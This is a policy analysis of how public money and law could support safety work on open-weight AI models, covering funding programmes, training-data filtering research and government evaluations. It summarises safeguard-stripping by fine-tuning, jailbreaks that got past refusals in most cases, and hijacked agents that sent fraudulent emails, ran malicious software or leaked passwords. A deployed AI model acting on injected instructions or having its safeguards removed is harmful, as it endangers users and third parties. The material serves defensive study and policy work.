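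The volunteer's position under the FRONTIER Act is unclear. The bill's measure of a model's computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by "the developer". On one reading, the volunteer, who spent perhaps $200 on fine-tuning, has produced a new frontier model and must publish a report on it, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. On a more natural reading, the volunteer isn't a frontier developer because they did not use 10^26 operations themselves. Congress could clarify this by adopting a rule like the European Commission's, which treats someone as the provider of a new model only after a very large modification.

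Even a clear rule would not help much against someone who posts under a false name. The ability that makes the modified model dangerous was already in the chip maker's weights, and the volunteer only exposed it. The danger test is therefore most useful if the chip maker must apply it before publication, to a copy that its own testers have tried to strip of safeguards.

A legislature could combine these criteria, using each for a limited purpose. Developers of large models would have to test them thoroughly, while developers of smaller models would start with a cheap screening test. The results would determine who owed the heavier safety duties. Releasing a model under a free licence would excuse its developer only from documenting what users could learn by examining the model. Developers without income could get lower fees and less paperwork, but a company with $3 billion in the bank would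 not qualify. Under these rules, the university group would have to pay for a $2,000 screening test, and the chip maker would have to test its model thoroughly before giving it away.

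## How can public money pay for safety work on open models?

The university group could probably afford a $2,000 screening test, but somebody would have to develop the test first. Suppose development costs $3 million, and a reliable test would be worth $10,000 to each of 960 publishers of smaller models. Their combined gain of $9.6 million is more than three times the cost, but no single publisher would spend $3 million to gain $10,000.

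The publishers could split the bill for the test at $3,125 each. But every publisher has a reason to refuse, because one that doesn't pay can still use the test, and the others owe only about $3 more. The inventor could try to sell the test instead, but outsiders can't check whether a secret test works, and anyone can copy a published one. Economists call such a test a public good, because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Governments usually fund public goods from taxes, which nobody can opt out of.

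Private money covers part of the work. A company tests its own models because a scandal would drive customers away, and a few companies gain enough from open models to fund safety work for everyone. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more people run their own models. Private funding is likely to be scarcest for research that matters mainly after a model's weights are released, such as making safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. Companies that keep their weights private have less use for this research, and many of the open-model publishers who need it have no income.

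Governments, like publishers, have some reason to wait for others to pay. If Britain pays for a better test, American publishers can use it for free.

### Six ways to spend the money

| Form of funding | Problem it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | nobody can sell the result | reviewers have to guess which ideas will work |
| Free computing time | researchers can't afford to run or retrain large models | it doesn't pay anyone's salary |
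| Government testing bodies | publishers lack specialist testers and secret information about weapons | companies offer the same experts more money |
| Prizes | the funder knows what it wants but not who can do it | entrants pay their own costs until they win |
| Maintenance funds | volunteers have no time to repair tools that everyone uses | the need never ends |
| Publicly built models | researchers can't see how commercial models were trained | most of the money goes on making the model work |

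A prize suits a problem with a clear test of success. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. The winning team received $4 million, and the rules required finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. Rules for a prize that rewards making a model safe would be much harder to write, and contestants would aim at whatever the judges measured.

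Free computing time has wide support in Congress. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives American researchers and students access to computing and data. Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make it permanent because he fears that large companies will otherwise do all the advanced research in private, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). His bill passed the House science committee in June by 29 votes to none. The resource is for AI research in general, so safety researchers would compete for computing time with people who want to build better models.

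### Money for building open models

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes OLMo, leads the project with four universities. Ai2 will use the money to build open models for scientists that handle images as well as text, because university laboratories can no longer afford to create or study powerful models themselves.

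The NSF pays its share through a cooperative agreement, which involves the agency more closely than an ordinary grant would. The project's computing cluster came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), which announced the cluster, argued that open projects get more from each hour of computing because in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than the final model. On a $10 million project, that would be $8.2 million of experiments that other laboratories could learn from instead of repeating. The estimate is Ai2's own, and Ai2 has an interest in a high figure. Other laboratories would also still repeat some experiments because their models differ. Even if they could reuse only a quarter of the work, each would start with about $2 million worth of results.

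Very little of OMAI's work is safety research. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists eight releases up to March 2026, all of them models or training methods, including a model that understands video and a set of coding agents. Still, fully open models are useful to safety researchers, who can trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, used OLMo to study how the number of times a name appears in that data affects which facts a model recognises. Outside researchers could not do such a study on a model whose training data is secret. Some, but not all, of OMAI's $152 million should therefore count as safety spending.

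OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, is building open language models that cover all the EU's official languages. The project runs for three years from February 2025 on a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training, even where they already held older copies of the pages. Other model publishers could adapt that method for their own copyright policies under the AI Act.

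### Money for safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to check that they do. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft joined. Its other backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers can apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get free computing from Amazon. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned a second for the summer of 2026.

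The fund doesn't specialise in open models, so publishers of weights will benefit from only some of its projects. A method that uses a model's internal workings to detect when it is lying could help anyone who has the weights, but a system that monitors AI agents on a company's servers would not help with a model running on a private computer.

California has plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which Senator Wiener first proposed in SB 1047 and then included in SB 53. SB 53 creates a group of academics, state officials and others to design the cluster, which should support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and SB 53 provided no money. The state would then have to pay to build the cluster. If it does, legislators will need to decide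 how much computing time to reserve for safety research, because the cluster's goals are broad enough that a start-up training a chatbot could also claim to meet them by making AI more equitable.

### What the Great American AI Act would fund

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money than its British counterpart, which has had about £66 million a year. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

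The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2029. An authorisation normally sets only the most a programme can receive, and Congress decides the actual amount in a separate yearly budget. None of the $100 million is reserved for open models, and it would also have to pay for running the draft's rules on frontier developers, including licensing their auditors.

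The draft bill would give CAISI income outside the yearly budget by letting it charge fees to auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could not exceed the cost of CAISI's work, and it could spend them without asking Congress again. Large companies that keep their weights private would therefore help pay for tests that volunteers could use. But the whole section, including the fees, would expire three years after the bill became law.

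CAISI would also have to keep whatever companies gave it confidential unless they agreed to publication. Companies would probably refuse to share sensitive information otherwise. But publication matters for a public good, because open developers would learn far more from CAISI's tests than from a confidential evaluation of somebody else's model. Under the draft, CAISI would have to develop and publish tools and guidelines, including on attacks hidden in the files that store a model's weights.

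Several other clauses could help open projects:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could give grants to people who maintain critical open-source software, for repairs, upkeep and security audits.
- Large developers would have to let the same maintainers use their frontier models to look for security flaws, subject to reasonable controls.
- A testing programme run by the Departments of Energy and Commerce would develop automated tests, including some that need little computing power.
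- The White House science office would run prize competitions on subjects that include interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers.

The grants to maintainers have no stated budget. CISA would set their size and length within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and the scheme would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. To qualify, a maintainer would have to be based in the United States, look after a widely used program that CISA considers critical, and show that they need help and can use it well.

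The draft defines open-source software by its "human-readable source code", which model weights are not, so the four volunteers could not get a grant for the medical model. People who maintain the programs used to train or run models could. The rule on location is also awkward, because an American hospital that depends on foreign software would gain as much from an audit of it as from an audit of a program maintained in Ohio. For example, the lead developer of curl, a free program that moves data between billions of devices, is Daniel Stenberg, who lives in Sweden.

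#### Where the clauses stand

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft for comment on 4 June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass. Its sponsors have since split it up. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). CAISI's funding is in another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee passed 29–0 in June. That bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million over six years, compared with $300 million over three years in the draft.

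Almost everyone involved wanted more than $20 million for CAISI. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's senior Democrat supported him, and its Republican chairman, Babin, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be even higher. Roll Call reported that Obernolte then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more elsewhere. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI pay them up to the vice president's salary.

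The committee did add research on explaining and interpreting AI to CAISI's duties, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. It also approved a bill for a voluntary national programme to collect reports of flaws in AI, which testers of open models could use to report what they find. The ten bills it approved that day didn't include the grants for maintainers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the ten bills were still waiting for a House vote in mid-September and face the same January deadline.

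### What happened after Heartbleed

Governments have already paid for widely used free software. In April 2014 researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. The flaw let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory and affected roughly half a million websites. Some of the richest companies in the world used OpenSSL, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time.

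Companies were the first to help. Within weeks, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others promised $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. A 2020 study by James Walden, a computer scientist at Northern Kentucky University, found that by the end of 2016 OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month as before. They had also found and fixed 91 security flaws and made the code considerably simpler.

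Walden's study can't show how much of OpenSSL's improvement after Heartbleed came from the money, because the scandal also brought volunteers and publicity. But it shows that counting known flaws is a poor way to judge a project. OpenSSL had few known flaws before Heartbleed because hardly anyone was looking for them, and the same could be true of an open model with few known flaws.

The companies' response also suggests that businesses will sometimes pay for a public good without being taxed. But these companies paid only after a disaster had shown them what they could lose, and they chose projects that they depended on. Waiting for a disaster would be worse with open model weights, because a fix can't reach every copy.

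Germany set up a permanent public fund in 2022, now called the Sovereign Tech Agency. It pays developers in any country to work on basic open-source software, and curl was among its first projects. It normally signs a contract for specified work instead of giving a general grant, so developers know what they have to deliver and officials can check that they delivered it. By late 2024 it had spent more than €23 million on about 60 projects, an average of roughly €380,000 each.

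One of those projects was PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In 2024 the agency paid for specialists to audit the security of PHP's most critical code. They reported 27 problems, 17 of which affected security, and PHP's developers released fixes. This result is measurable, but nobody can say how many attacks the fixes prevented, and the same is true of most of the agency's work. The best evidence that its funding is useful is that it paid for repairs that the projects' many commercial users had not paid for.

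Maintenance funding would suit the software around open models better than the models themselves. Many developers used to store weights in a file format that could run hidden malicious code when someone opened the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format and, with EleutherAI and Stability AI, paid for an independent audit of it in 2023. A maintenance fund could pay for more such audits, and users would benefit when they updated the software. A volunteer's medical model also needs upkeep, but most of that work is answering error reports, updating warnings and testing new versions.

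### Small sums and yearly budgets

Public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with private investment in AI. The $3 billion Safe Superintelligence has raised from investors would fund CAISI at its present level for 300 years. Governments can't match the companies' spending, and researchers who can afford to study only small models may miss dangers that appear in larger ones.

Safety research on open models can start from a model that somebody else has already paid to train. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a $200,000 grant would buy 100,000 hours. If fine-tuning a small model to remove its safeguards took 25 hours of chip time, a researcher could run the experiment 4,000 times under different conditions. Training a frontier model would take hundreds of times as much computing as the grant would buy. Other research costs more than fine-tuning because it requires training models from scratch.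 For example, to learn whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, researchers have to train models with and without that material. Publicly built models are useful for this work because their makers can share the data and training code.

The timing of the money may be a bigger problem than the amount. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation) reports that American agencies are operating on temporary funding that runs out on 11 December 2026, and that Congress has not settled their budgets for the rest of the fiscal year. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 despite the $5 billion pledge. On those terms, a laboratory can't easily offer someone a three-year job when an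 AI company is offering a permanent one.

Longer awards make funding more secure, but they can still be cancelled. In spring 2025, the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants it had already made. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI carry unspent money into the next year, which would protect it from late budgets but not from a government that wants to close it.

### Who chooses the research

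Those cancellations were also political. Many of the grants concerned diversity or misinformation, which the Trump administration did not want to fund. In the same year, the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the British institute stopped working on bias. OMAI has benefited from politics so far. The NSF presented it as part of the White House's plan for American "dominance" in AI, which may protect its budget for now but could count against it under a president with other priorities.

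Elected politicians are entitled to influence how governments spend taxes, and private donors also choose topics, without asking voters. This influence is most dangerous when one government pays for nearly all the work on a subject. A project with British, Canadian and charitable funders can survive if one of them loses interest.

Companies bring a different kind of influence. Nvidia provides just over half of OMAI's money, and the cluster runs on Nvidia's chips, so software that Ai2 develops there may work best on Nvidia hardware. OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI has said that its contribution doesn't influence which projects the institute selects, but researchers might still avoid proposing work that could embarrass a sponsor or help its open competitors.

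Refusing corporate money would remove that worry but mean less research. With only the NSF's contribution, OMAI would have had less than half its budget. It seems more sensible to take the money but give companies no say in which projects are chosen or whether to publish.

### Research that makes models stronger

Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it safer. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The training made the model less likely to produce harmful answers and far more useful, which helped start a commercial race.

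This problem is worse for programmes that build models. Olmo Hybrid, one of OMAI's models, matches earlier models with about half the training data in some cases, according to Ai2. That saves universities money but also makes compute thresholds go out of date sooner.

Ai2 could reply that companies look for the same savings and keep them secret, so publication gives outsiders knowledge that the leading developers may already have. Olmo Hybrid also has only 7 billion parameters, which puts it far from the frontier. Both points are reasonable for this model, but they would be weaker for a method that let a small group train something close to the frontier, because it would mostly benefit people who couldn't have found the method themselves.

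### Conditions on grants

Funders could deal with some of these problems through the terms they set:

- **A share for safety.** A public model programme could have to spend a fixed part of its budget on testing and safety research. Ten per cent of OMAI's budget would be $15.2 million, more than CAISI gets in a year.
- **Open results.** Researchers would publish their tests, data and failed experiments, apart from details that would help someone build a weapon.
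- **Upkeep after release.** The award would include money to answer reports of flaws and update documentation for several years.
- **No corporate veto.** Sponsors could advise on topics but could not select projects or delay publication, and researchers would disclose who paid them.
- **A check for misuse.** Someone outside the project would consider whether the results might increase dangerous capabilities before the researchers published them.

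The last condition is the hardest to get right because a reviewer can't always tell what a result will make possible, and a government could use the review to suppress findings it disliked. A short deadline would limit that power, especially if researchers could publish once it passed.

Each condition also takes time to meet, which is harder for volunteers than for a university with a grants office. The Sovereign Tech Agency's contracts suit an established project better than a group of four people who have never managed a budget. A free test would be more useful to that group than a grant because they would have nothing to administer. The low-cost tests in the Great American AI Act draft might meet that need, but the Office of Rep. Trahan notes that national laboratories would have to charge for resources used in the testing programme unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the cost. Congress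 could write a waiver into the bill for anyone who gives a model away and earns nothing from it.

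## What has publicly funded research done for the safety of open models?

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, have done much of the relevant work so far. AISI helped to test one of the most durable safeguards yet found for open models, and it gives away the software it uses for its evaluations. CAISI has compared Chinese open models with American ones.

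### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Fine-tuning easily undoes a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring that knowledge at all. Seven of the ten authors worked at AISI and the other three at EleutherAI. EleutherAI led the training, and AISI's researchers led the attacks on the finished models, using Isambard, a British public supercomputer. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips for developing the training-data filter, so public money paid for only part of the project.

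The researchers were concerned about biological weapons but worked with a safer substitute. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. To keep this knowledge out of a model, they filtered its training data in two stages:

1. A text search looked for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed this check and stayed in.
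2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed those above a set score.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search flagged, or 8.4 per cent of the main training data. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

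Many questions in WMDP-Bio are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The filtered models showed no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects. But those subjects did not include virology or medical genetics, which overlap heavily with the material the filter was meant to remove, so a virologist would probably find a filtered model less useful.

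### Can fine-tuning put the knowledge back?

The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights). Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner.

The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, as an honest downstream developer might. The table compares the two methods.

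| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | works | works |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | still works | soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on the removed kind of text | resists up to 10,000 steps | fails more than ten times sooner |
| Missing text supplied with the question | fails | works |
| Fine-tuning and supplied text together | fails | fails |

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to read, so it fails when someone supplies the missing text. A filtered model has still learned English, ordinary biology and how to answer questions about a passage. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the relevant summary.

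The questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could turn a set of papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can find the text to give the model can also read it themselves. But a capable model might still explain the text or connect it with other sources, and models with search tools can find the text without the user's help.

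Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Even if each attack took that long, renting the chips at $4 an hour would cost less than $150. The researchers think good training text is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But only the first attacker has to pay, because anyone who restores the knowledge can post the new weights for others to download.

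Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn a precise scientific fact but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere. They also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology to the training data to confuse the model. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score.

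The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. By the usual estimate, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/4,400 of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A cleverer attack might succeed where the ones tested failed.

Several large companies had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how well this worked. For *Deep Ignorance*, they published their models and the code for their filter, and withheld only the documents the filter removed. This openness is the strongest argument for public funding here, because a small developer can't copy a method that a company keeps secret.

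### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later researchers have tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It acknowledges that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly. For closed models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the unfiltered one. A publisher of open weights could similarly release the filtered model and host the unfiltered one, but volunteers rarely have the servers or staff for that.

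*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied data filtering to specialised biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. That is encouraging because filtering would be of little use for frontier models if its effect weakened as models grew.

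In *DETER*, a paper from EPFL, a public university in Switzerland, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the main training data and paused training at intervals to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting such text. Restoring the medical knowledge of a model with 1 billion parameters then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

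Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved in larger models. Suppression makes fine-tuning as hard for honest developers as for attackers, so the four volunteers in the medical example would struggle to adapt a treated model to doctors' notes. A publisher should therefore suppress only a narrow subject with few legitimate users, such as producing biological weapons.

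It isn't yet clear which training text to filter out. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but note that researchers have not established which text produces which abilities. This is a particular problem for hacking, because a model might learn to attack software largely from ordinary programming lessons and bug reports, and removing those would make it a poor programmer.

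### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published its first large evaluation of Chinese open models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests.

The largest differences were in security. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated office and came across malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on leading American models. Some sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software or gave away passwords. In another set, when CAISI used a common trick for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model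 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The comparison isn't entirely like for like. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, so part of the difference between 94 and 8 per cent may come from filters the companies run outside the models. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights, but NIST's announcement doesn't include a separate figure for it.

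CAISI could reply that downstream developers receive the bare weights. That justifies the agent tests well, because a clinic that builds an assistant on an open model wants it to ignore malicious instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. The argument is weaker for the refusal tests, since stronger refusals would deter only people who lack the skill to remove them.

The results are also open to a political objection. CAISI evaluated Chinese models on instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, it said that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model did not mean endorsing it. Lutnick's remarks give Chinese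 developers an excuse to ignore the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

Some of the findings also went out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests, though about eight months behind the leading American models in ability.

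### Newer open models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods more fully and has more mixed results. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked the model. It also resisted CAISI's automatically designed attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as closed American models. Developers can evidently improve security against hijacking without keeping a model's weights private.

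GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. CAISI left the American models' external filters on for these safeguard tests and turned them off only when it measured ability. CAISI notes that the results of these tests all understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 after removing its safeguards.

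AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting similar attacks. On 17 September, CAISI published its latest evaluation of an open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. In their own tests for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, they used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They add that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

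It is uncertain whether CAISI will keep publishing such work. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. NIST has since listed new draft guidance from the centre, now renamed CAISSI, but no evaluation of an open model after GLM-5.3.

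*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December by Britain's AISI, continues the institute's work by comparing how well the two models break into three simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after the June release of the closed model it matched. Neither model completed the hardest network. In AISI's view, the gap gives defenders advance notice of which capabilities will soon be available without a closed model's protections.

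### Free software for testing models

AISI released Inspect, its program for evaluating AI models, for free in May 2024, so small developers that can't run a testing institute can still use one's software. A tester chooses a set of tasks and a way of marking the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks, including ones that take many steps, and keeps a detailed record so that other people can check the result or repeat the test on another model. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests of skills such as coding and reasoning, so volunteers don't have to design their own.

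More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, according to AISI. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect. CAISI used Inspect for some of the tests on GLM-5.2, so American taxpayers have benefited from British spending.

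AISI's named users are mostly professional evaluators. Their work still helps open developers, who can run the same tests on their own models before release and compare the scores. To use Inspect, though, developers have to pay for computing and need someone who understands what the scores mean. In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the rest of its system, including how to run untrusted code safely and how to host very large open models. A university could use the guide to build a small testing laboratory, but four volunteers with one model would probably need only the ready-made tests.

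### Could a small project afford to filter?

This research suggests that some safeguards built in before release can survive fine-tuning. Filtering specialised knowledge of biological weapons out of the training data makes an open model safer, and this protection withstands much more fine-tuning than trained-in refusals do. But the best evidence for filtering concerns biology, while the public evaluations show open models improving quickly at hacking, where nobody has shown that filtering works. Legislators could reasonably expect developers of capable models to filter out this biological knowledge, but they should not treat a filter as proof that a model is safe.

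For anyone training a model from scratch, the cost is manageable. The *Deep Ignorance* filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 hours of chip time, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 an hour. If the cost rises in line with the amount of text, the filter would cost the following for larger projects:

| Training data | Cost of filtering |
|---|---|
| 550 billion tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | $5,800 |
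| 3 trillion tokens, as in a university's 7-billion-parameter model | $31,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens, as in a large company's model | $157,000 |

Training the university's model would cost about $175,000 at the same price, so filtering would add about 18 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues put the figure at only 0.83 per cent because they count the second stage's operations instead of the hours the chips were in use. The chips were apparently running well below capacity, so better engineering should reduce the cost. A university could also use only the text search, which runs on ordinary processors, if it was willing to lose more harmless biology text. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training could hardly argue that it can't afford $157,000.

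The four volunteers can't use the method because somebody else has already trained their model. They couldn't comply with a law that required every developer to filter. They can start from a filtered model if its publisher has documented the filter and somebody has checked it.

A public institute would be well suited to run that check, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly the knowledge returned. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would cost less than $150, though a larger model would cost more. The institute would also need staff who could handle the training text safely. Every downstream developer could then rely on the result without repeating the test.

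## How would the three tools work together, and do they reach models made abroad?

A public institute's test is more useful to a small publisher if the result has legal consequences. Suppose a country passes a law that combines all three tools, with details and figures invented here to show how they would fit together. Testers try to remove a model's safeguards and train it in dangerous skills, then give it a danger score from 0 to 100.

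| Danger score | Publisher's duties | If somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| below 30 | a $2,000 screening test | ordinary negligence law |
| 30 to 70 | documentation and answers to reports of flaws | safe harbour, if the publisher had a thorough test done before release |
| above 70 | the same, and the thorough test is compulsory | ordinary negligence law, with no safe harbour |

The thorough test costs $200,000, and public funding covers it if the publisher earns nothing from the model. A rich company would hesitate to publish a model that scored above 70, because it would have to defend itself in court without protection. A publisher with no money has less to lose in a lawsuit, so the law would also have to include a power to block the release, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act.

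### A non-profit's model

A non-profit with six staff trains a language model to explain medical research to rural health workers. The screening test suggests a score well above 30, so the model isn't exempt. The non-profit expects publishing the model to bring in $150,000 in new grants. Meeting its duties would cost $30,000, and its expected liability is $100,000 outside the safe harbour or $20,000 inside it.

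| Choice | Thorough test | Duties | Expected liability | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the thorough test | none | $30,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Pay for the test | $200,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$100,000 |
| Let the public institute pay | none | $30,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The non-profit asks for the test only if it gets public money. Otherwise it releases an untested model and the safe harbour has no effect. The $200,000 is well spent only if the test prevents more than $200,000 of harm. The non-profit's own saving doesn't count, because the money it no longer expects to pay would have gone to victims.

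The model scores 58, and the non-profit publishes it. Fourteen months later, after 60,000 downloads, a researcher reports a new fine-tuning method that makes the model much better at biology. The institute repeats the test with this method, and the model scores 74.

Ending the safe harbour at that moment would leave the non-profit liable for copies it can't recall, but continuing it unconditionally would give the non-profit no reason to act. The law could instead let it keep its protection if, within seven days, it took the weights down, asked other hosts to do the same and warned its users. If it missed the deadline, it would lose protection for every later injury. Limiting this loss to injuries from copies downloaded after the retest would be hard to apply, because a victim can rarely show when an attacker downloaded a model.

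If the institute announces the new score, it tells attackers which model to look for, so it should first give the publisher and the hosts a few days to respond.

### How the tools help and hinder each other

The safe harbour also helps the institute see more models. A publisher might refuse even a free test for fear of creating a record of what it knew, but publishers will ask for the test if it also earns them protection.

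The exemption keeps the cost down. If screening clears 950 of 1,000 models in a year, and 15 of the other 50 belong to publishers without income, the institute would spend $3 million on thorough tests. That is nearly a third of CAISI's current budget, but far less than thoroughly testing all 1,000 would cost.

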